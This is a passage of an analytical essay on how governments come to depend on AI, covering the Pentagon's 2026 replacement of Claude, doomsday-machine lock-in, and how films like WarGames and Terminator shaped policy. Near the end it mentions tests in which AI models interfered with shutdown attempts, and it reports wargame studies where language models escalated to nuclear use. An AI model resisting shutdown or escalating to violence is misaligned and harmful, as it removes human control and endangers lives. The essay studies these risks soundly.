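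Substitutes appeared quickly. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks, and by April generals were calling small AI companies (Stone 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

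Both men had reasons to say the change was easy. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir profits from software that lets customers switch models. Little is publicly known about what the change cost, how many exemptions Davies granted or whether every contractor met the deadline. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, but blamed the restrictions on those systems more than the new models.

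Even allowing for this, the Pentagon seems to have replaced most of a widely used system in about seven months, although no competitor was running on its classified networks at the start. This is good evidence that people can remove a useful machine when they have substitutes and a deadline.

The Pentagon changed suppliers, as the pensions office could, but it remained as dependent on AI as before, so the change is not evidence that it could give up AI. Sankar said that planning a thousand strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, while one person with AI can do it in four hours. If he is right, producing such a plan every working day by the old method would take about 500 planners.

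The remedies officials drew from the episode should make the next supplier easier to remove, but they have the same limit, because they do not keep analysts in practice at working without AI. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. In June President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026) that the underlying problem was dependence on single suppliers, and that officials would have to write the policy into each contract for it to last.

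The removal might also be hard to reverse. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October a group of former officials asked that court to reconsider, according to a later article by Vincent (2026) for the defence news site DefenseScoop. If Anthropic wins, offices that have just retrained their staff may be reluctant to switch back.

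### Useful machines inside a deterrent

In a March memo, Davies told commanders to remove Anthropic's products first from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. News reports of the memo do not explain what Claude did in those systems, if anything. She also limited exemptions to mission-critical work for which "no viable alternative exists". These rules conflict because a nuclear command post has the strongest reason to remove a suspect program, but if it cannot work without the program, it also has the strongest claim to keep it.

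The dispute reportedly came to a head over a hypothetical nuclear attack. Exchange Monitor, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the two sides argued about whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile heading for the United States. A supplier's right to refuse certain uses is an inconvenience in office software, but in missile defence it looks more like an off switch in an outsider's hands. The Pentagon insisted that no supplier should be able to limit its lawful use of the machine, though it did not ask for one that nobody could stop. Its position is a mild form of the reasoning that leads the makers of Colossus to seal it off.

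Claude Mythos, a more advanced Anthropic model, was harder for the government to give up. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that important tests of its ability to break into heavily protected foreign networks were under way. A recently departed official said that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament". The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, was still using Mythos in June, and Trump's order left open the possibility of a waiver.

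When the pensions computer stops, people lose the payments it would have made. When a country gives up a weapon or a hacking tool, it also gives an advantage to any rival that keeps one. Retraining staff would not remove that advantage. The country would need an equally good substitute or an agreement that the rival would stop too. The government had several substitutes for Claude in Maven but apparently none as good as Mythos, which probably explains why it removed Claude and kept Mythos, although the same company made both.

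A government might turn a useful machine into a committed one without deciding to build a doomsday machine. Suppose an air force buys a computer to sort warnings of missile attack, and officers check its conclusions. After ten years most of those officers have retired, and replacing the computer would cost 50 units, as at the pensions office. The government now depends on the computer and worries that an enemy could disable it. It therefore moves the computer underground and sets the missile silos to launch if the computer stops transmitting, as in *WarGames*. From then on, removing the computer would cause a catastrophe by launching the missiles.

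A country could come to depend on a machine through a series of steps, each of which would look reasonable to the people taking it. An enemy would then have a reason to attack the machine, and its owner would want to protect it. Kahn's listeners rejected his doomsday machine, but he had described the whole device to them at once, and people may be less likely to reject one that they adopt gradually.

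The best time to prevent this is before anyone connects the silos, and a good fallback would remove the main reason for connecting them. If trained officers at another site could take over within minutes, an enemy would gain little by disabling the computer. The fallback would strengthen the deterrent and make the computer easier to replace, whereas a known override makes a deterrent at least slightly less credible. Each SAGE centre had two complete computers for much the same reason. But two copies of one program can share a fault, so the second site would need a different program or people who can do the work themselves.

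Engineers who inherited the finished system would have to undo the steps in reverse order. They would first remove the launch rule from the silos while the computer was still running, so that its silence would no longer trigger a launch. After that, they could treat it like the pensions computer and spend several years training officers to replace it.

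## Have these stories helped or misled thinking about AI?

People are more likely to stop a machine from becoming impossible to remove if they recognise what is happening, and many know the problem mainly from films. Defenders of the stories can point to Ronald Reagan, who acted on *WarGames* within days of watching it. Critics think the same films have taught people to look out for the wrong kind of machine.

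### Reagan's question

Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote *WarGames*, had known Ronald and Nancy Reagan since childhood and arranged for them to see the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. MEL Magazine's account of what followed draws partly on Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. On 8 June Reagan described the plot at length to a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

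Fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings led to NSDD-145, a confidential directive of 17 September 1984 on the security of telecommunications and computers. NSDD-145 warned that the new machines were "highly susceptible to interception" and that hostile intelligence services were already breaking into them. It put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting the machines. Congress later took that power away, because Representative Jack Brooks and others did not want an agency meant to spy on foreigners involved in Americans' daily lives.

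The film also played a part in US lawmaking. Members of Congress introduced several bills against hacking in 1984, and committees watched clips from *WarGames* at their hearings. The first federal laws against hacking came out of this debate and led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law on the subject. The Camp David screening led to the directive, not to these laws, but retellings tend to merge the two stories. *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* (Trock, 2026), for example, credits the screening with sparking the country's first cybersecurity laws.

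Some of this might have happened without the film. The Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer did so quickly, so he evidently knew about the problem already. The Defense Department had for years ignored warnings about break-ins from Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who advised the film's writers, but Reagan's question was much harder to ignore. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it "the WarGames effect" when experts help make a frightening film so that people will take a danger seriously.

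But the directive and the laws dealt with intruders like David Lightman, the schoolboy who breaks into the WOPR. They did nothing about the rule in the silos, which would have made the WOPR just as dangerous to unplug even if nobody could have broken into it.

The WarGames writers had heard about automation as well as hacking. General James Hartinger, the NORAD commander who inspired the film's General Beringer, told them that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take people out of the loop so that it could move faster. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised on the film, believes it led both superpowers to take weapons systems offline and put more people in charge, but he gives no evidence. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, says it reinforced the president's wish to end the nuclear threat, but denies that any film changed Reagan's policy on nuclear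 weapons or the Soviet Union.

### Looking for Skynet

Skynet becomes self-aware on a known date, and its war begins when its operators try to switch it off. Anyone who expects AI to go wrong like this will watch for a military computer that suddenly turns hostile, but would not be alarmed by a pensions office that replaces a tenth of its clerks with AI every year. Paul Christiano began *What failure looks like* by setting aside the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect people to lose influence without any machine seizing power.

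In *The New York Times*, Ed Finn, who studies science fiction at Arizona State University, called stories about killer robots "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because people draw on them when deciding how these systems should work. In *Forget Skynet*, Rojas (2026) prefers HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), to Skynet as a warning, since the danger may be "what happens when it doesn't understand us". This is a better account of the motive, but HAL also kills people who plan to disconnect it, so a viewer who takes HAL as the warning will still expect a sudden attack by a single machine.

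WPS News' *Skynet, Colossus, and the Problem With Science-Fiction Apocalypses* (2026) argues that physical limits and human decisions determine what an AI can do. This is fair criticism of Skynet's rapid rise, which *Terminator 2* covers in a few lines. It is less fair to *Colossus* and *WarGames*, because in both films officials choose to hand over the missiles, and that choice leads to the trouble.

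The films can also make a real concern easier to dismiss. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and news organisations illustrate the subject with pictures of the Terminator. Opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to frighten the public. Officials may find it easier to dismiss a film than to answer a detailed argument about who can stop a weapon.

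Yet films have sometimes had the opposite effect. Kirby says that scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space threatening the Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" surrounding the danger, and that people took it more seriously afterwards. But an asteroid in a film is the same kind of object as a real one, whereas the Terminator is a time-travelling killer with a metal skeleton. A campaigner who borrows its image has to explain that the actual concern is a missile or drone that chooses its own targets.

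### What surveys of viewers found

Finn's argument depends on films changing what people think. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) tested this in a survey experiment, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so they would have the films in mind when giving their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the words "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

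The words made no difference, as Carpenter had found in an earlier survey. Reminding people of the films also had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

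These results count against the idea that campaigners can frighten the general public with a Terminator picture, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. With about 500 people in each half of the survey, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about six percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a real shift of that size. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to grow up watching science fiction. Heavy viewers may oppose the weapons because of the films, or the same temperament may lead them both to watch the films and to oppose the weapons.

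The comparison may also understate the films' influence, because the Terminator appears in stock photographs, memes and everyday conversation, where people who have never seen the films may still have absorbed the idea. A later American experiment tested the effect of pictures more directly, including some of menacing film AIs. The pictures alone did not change support for AI, but they could when researchers paired them with text about its promise or dangers.

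*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, though many had assumed they would. If stories about AI work the same way, they might affect what people think is justified to stop a machine more than whether they fear it. None of these studies examined whether films make people overlook slow dependence on machines, so that claim remains untested.

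Studying the average viewer may also miss some of the films' influence. Reagan was one viewer, and his question changed policy without any shift in public opinion. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that many people, himself included, do their jobs partly because of science fiction. Young and Carpenter found their effect among devoted fans. If such fans are common among people who build or regulate AI, films could influence decisions about AI while barely changing the results of a national survey.

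### Would a computer learn not to play?

Researchers can now test something like the ending of *WarGames*, in which the WOPR plays out every nuclear war and concludes that none can be won. Payne put three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026) and introduced the simulation to readers as "a WOPR" (*Shall we play a game?*, 2026).

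Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached what Payne classed as tactical, or battlefield, nuclear use. He counted every move at or above a certain level, including some that only threaten a larger strike, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be lower. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne had programmed a small chance that a move would turn into a more violent one. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to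 military targets".

No model chose any of the eight options for yielding, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. When Claude played itself, each side found the other's threats highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. This was a single game, but it suggests that a more believable threat doesn't always make an opponent more cautious.

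The models did not reach the WOPR's conclusion, but Payne's rules gave them little reason to. A side won by gaining enough territory, nuclear strikes on conventional forces helped it do so, and every game had a winner. The models could find several winning plans, while the WOPR gives up because it finds none. Norbert Wiener had foreseen this problem with machines trained on war games.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost every one against the other models. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of the time and reached the tactical nuclear level in every game. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. He also notes that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern and that newer models may behave differently.

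In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could use nuclear weapons to destroy an opponent that had none, winning at once with no risk of retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53 per cent of runs in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the language.

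Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English was alone enough to raise the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Another Claude model had translated the prompts, which could have affected the main comparison but not this test.

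In the largest of these tests, the models chose nuclear use far less often. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. Threats to use nuclear weapons were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to the same question agreeing only 43 per cent of the time.

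GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Study | The task | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one response to a crisis, with no game to win | Nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play up to 40 turns against a rival | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play against a rival, with a fixed last turn | Reached the tactical nuclear level in every game |
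| Touchent | Make the last move against a country that cannot retaliate | Launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on scenario and language |

Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest probably comes from what the researchers asked the model to do, since it was most willing to launch when launching guaranteed a win.

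None of the three studies compared the models with people facing the same choices, so they cannot show whether a general would have done better. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reported a separate wargame between AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows why such models escalate. Readers can easily miss that uncertainty in a headline like Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) noted that press coverage had made the models sound "bloodthirsty". A model that launches in one set-up and almost never in another is better described as unreliable than by a word that suits Skynet.

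Tests in which AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down give some support to the idea that an AI might resist being switched off, as Skynet does, though those models did not control nuclear weapons.

### The films in the arguments of 2026

American officials who watched *WarGames* in 1983 worried about the film's teenage hacker, but by 2026 commentators were more worried about the computer. Desai's *The ‘War Games’ problem* used the film to illustrate what happens when people give an AI agent a goal without controlling what it can do. Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) applied the comparison to a year in which well-known AI agents had been on a "hacking spree", and argued that such agents "don't go rogue". This argument usefully corrects the image of a rebellious machine by drawing attention to the people who set the agent's task and permissions, but it applies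 equally to a machine that anyone can switch off.

Crick (2026), in *Which games not to play*, came closer to the question of irrevocable control. He returned to the film to think about "the limits of delegation", and began with a scene he considers easy to overlook, the launch drill that persuades the Air Force to replace its officers with a computer. People who remember only the hacker and the final game may forget that the officials had a plausible reason for doing this.

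Many people used the films simply to express alarm. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and some AI executives then called for government oversight and a slower pace. CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026) recalls that many people on social media compared AI with Skynet that year. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, a film discussion for NPR, said old films about killer AI felt "more real than ever". These reactions describe the public mood, but they are not evidence that the danger will take the form shown in the films.

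In his CrimeReads essay, Keith Roysdon describes a brief shot in *Colossus* of a boy wearing a T-shirt with the Colossus logo as a crowd gathers to hear the computer announce its plans for humanity. Roysdon points out that somebody must be making and selling these shirts, and compares the boy with people who welcome AI today. The shot suggests that some of the people Colossus holds hostage admire it, and they might defend it even if engineers found a way to disarm the missiles.
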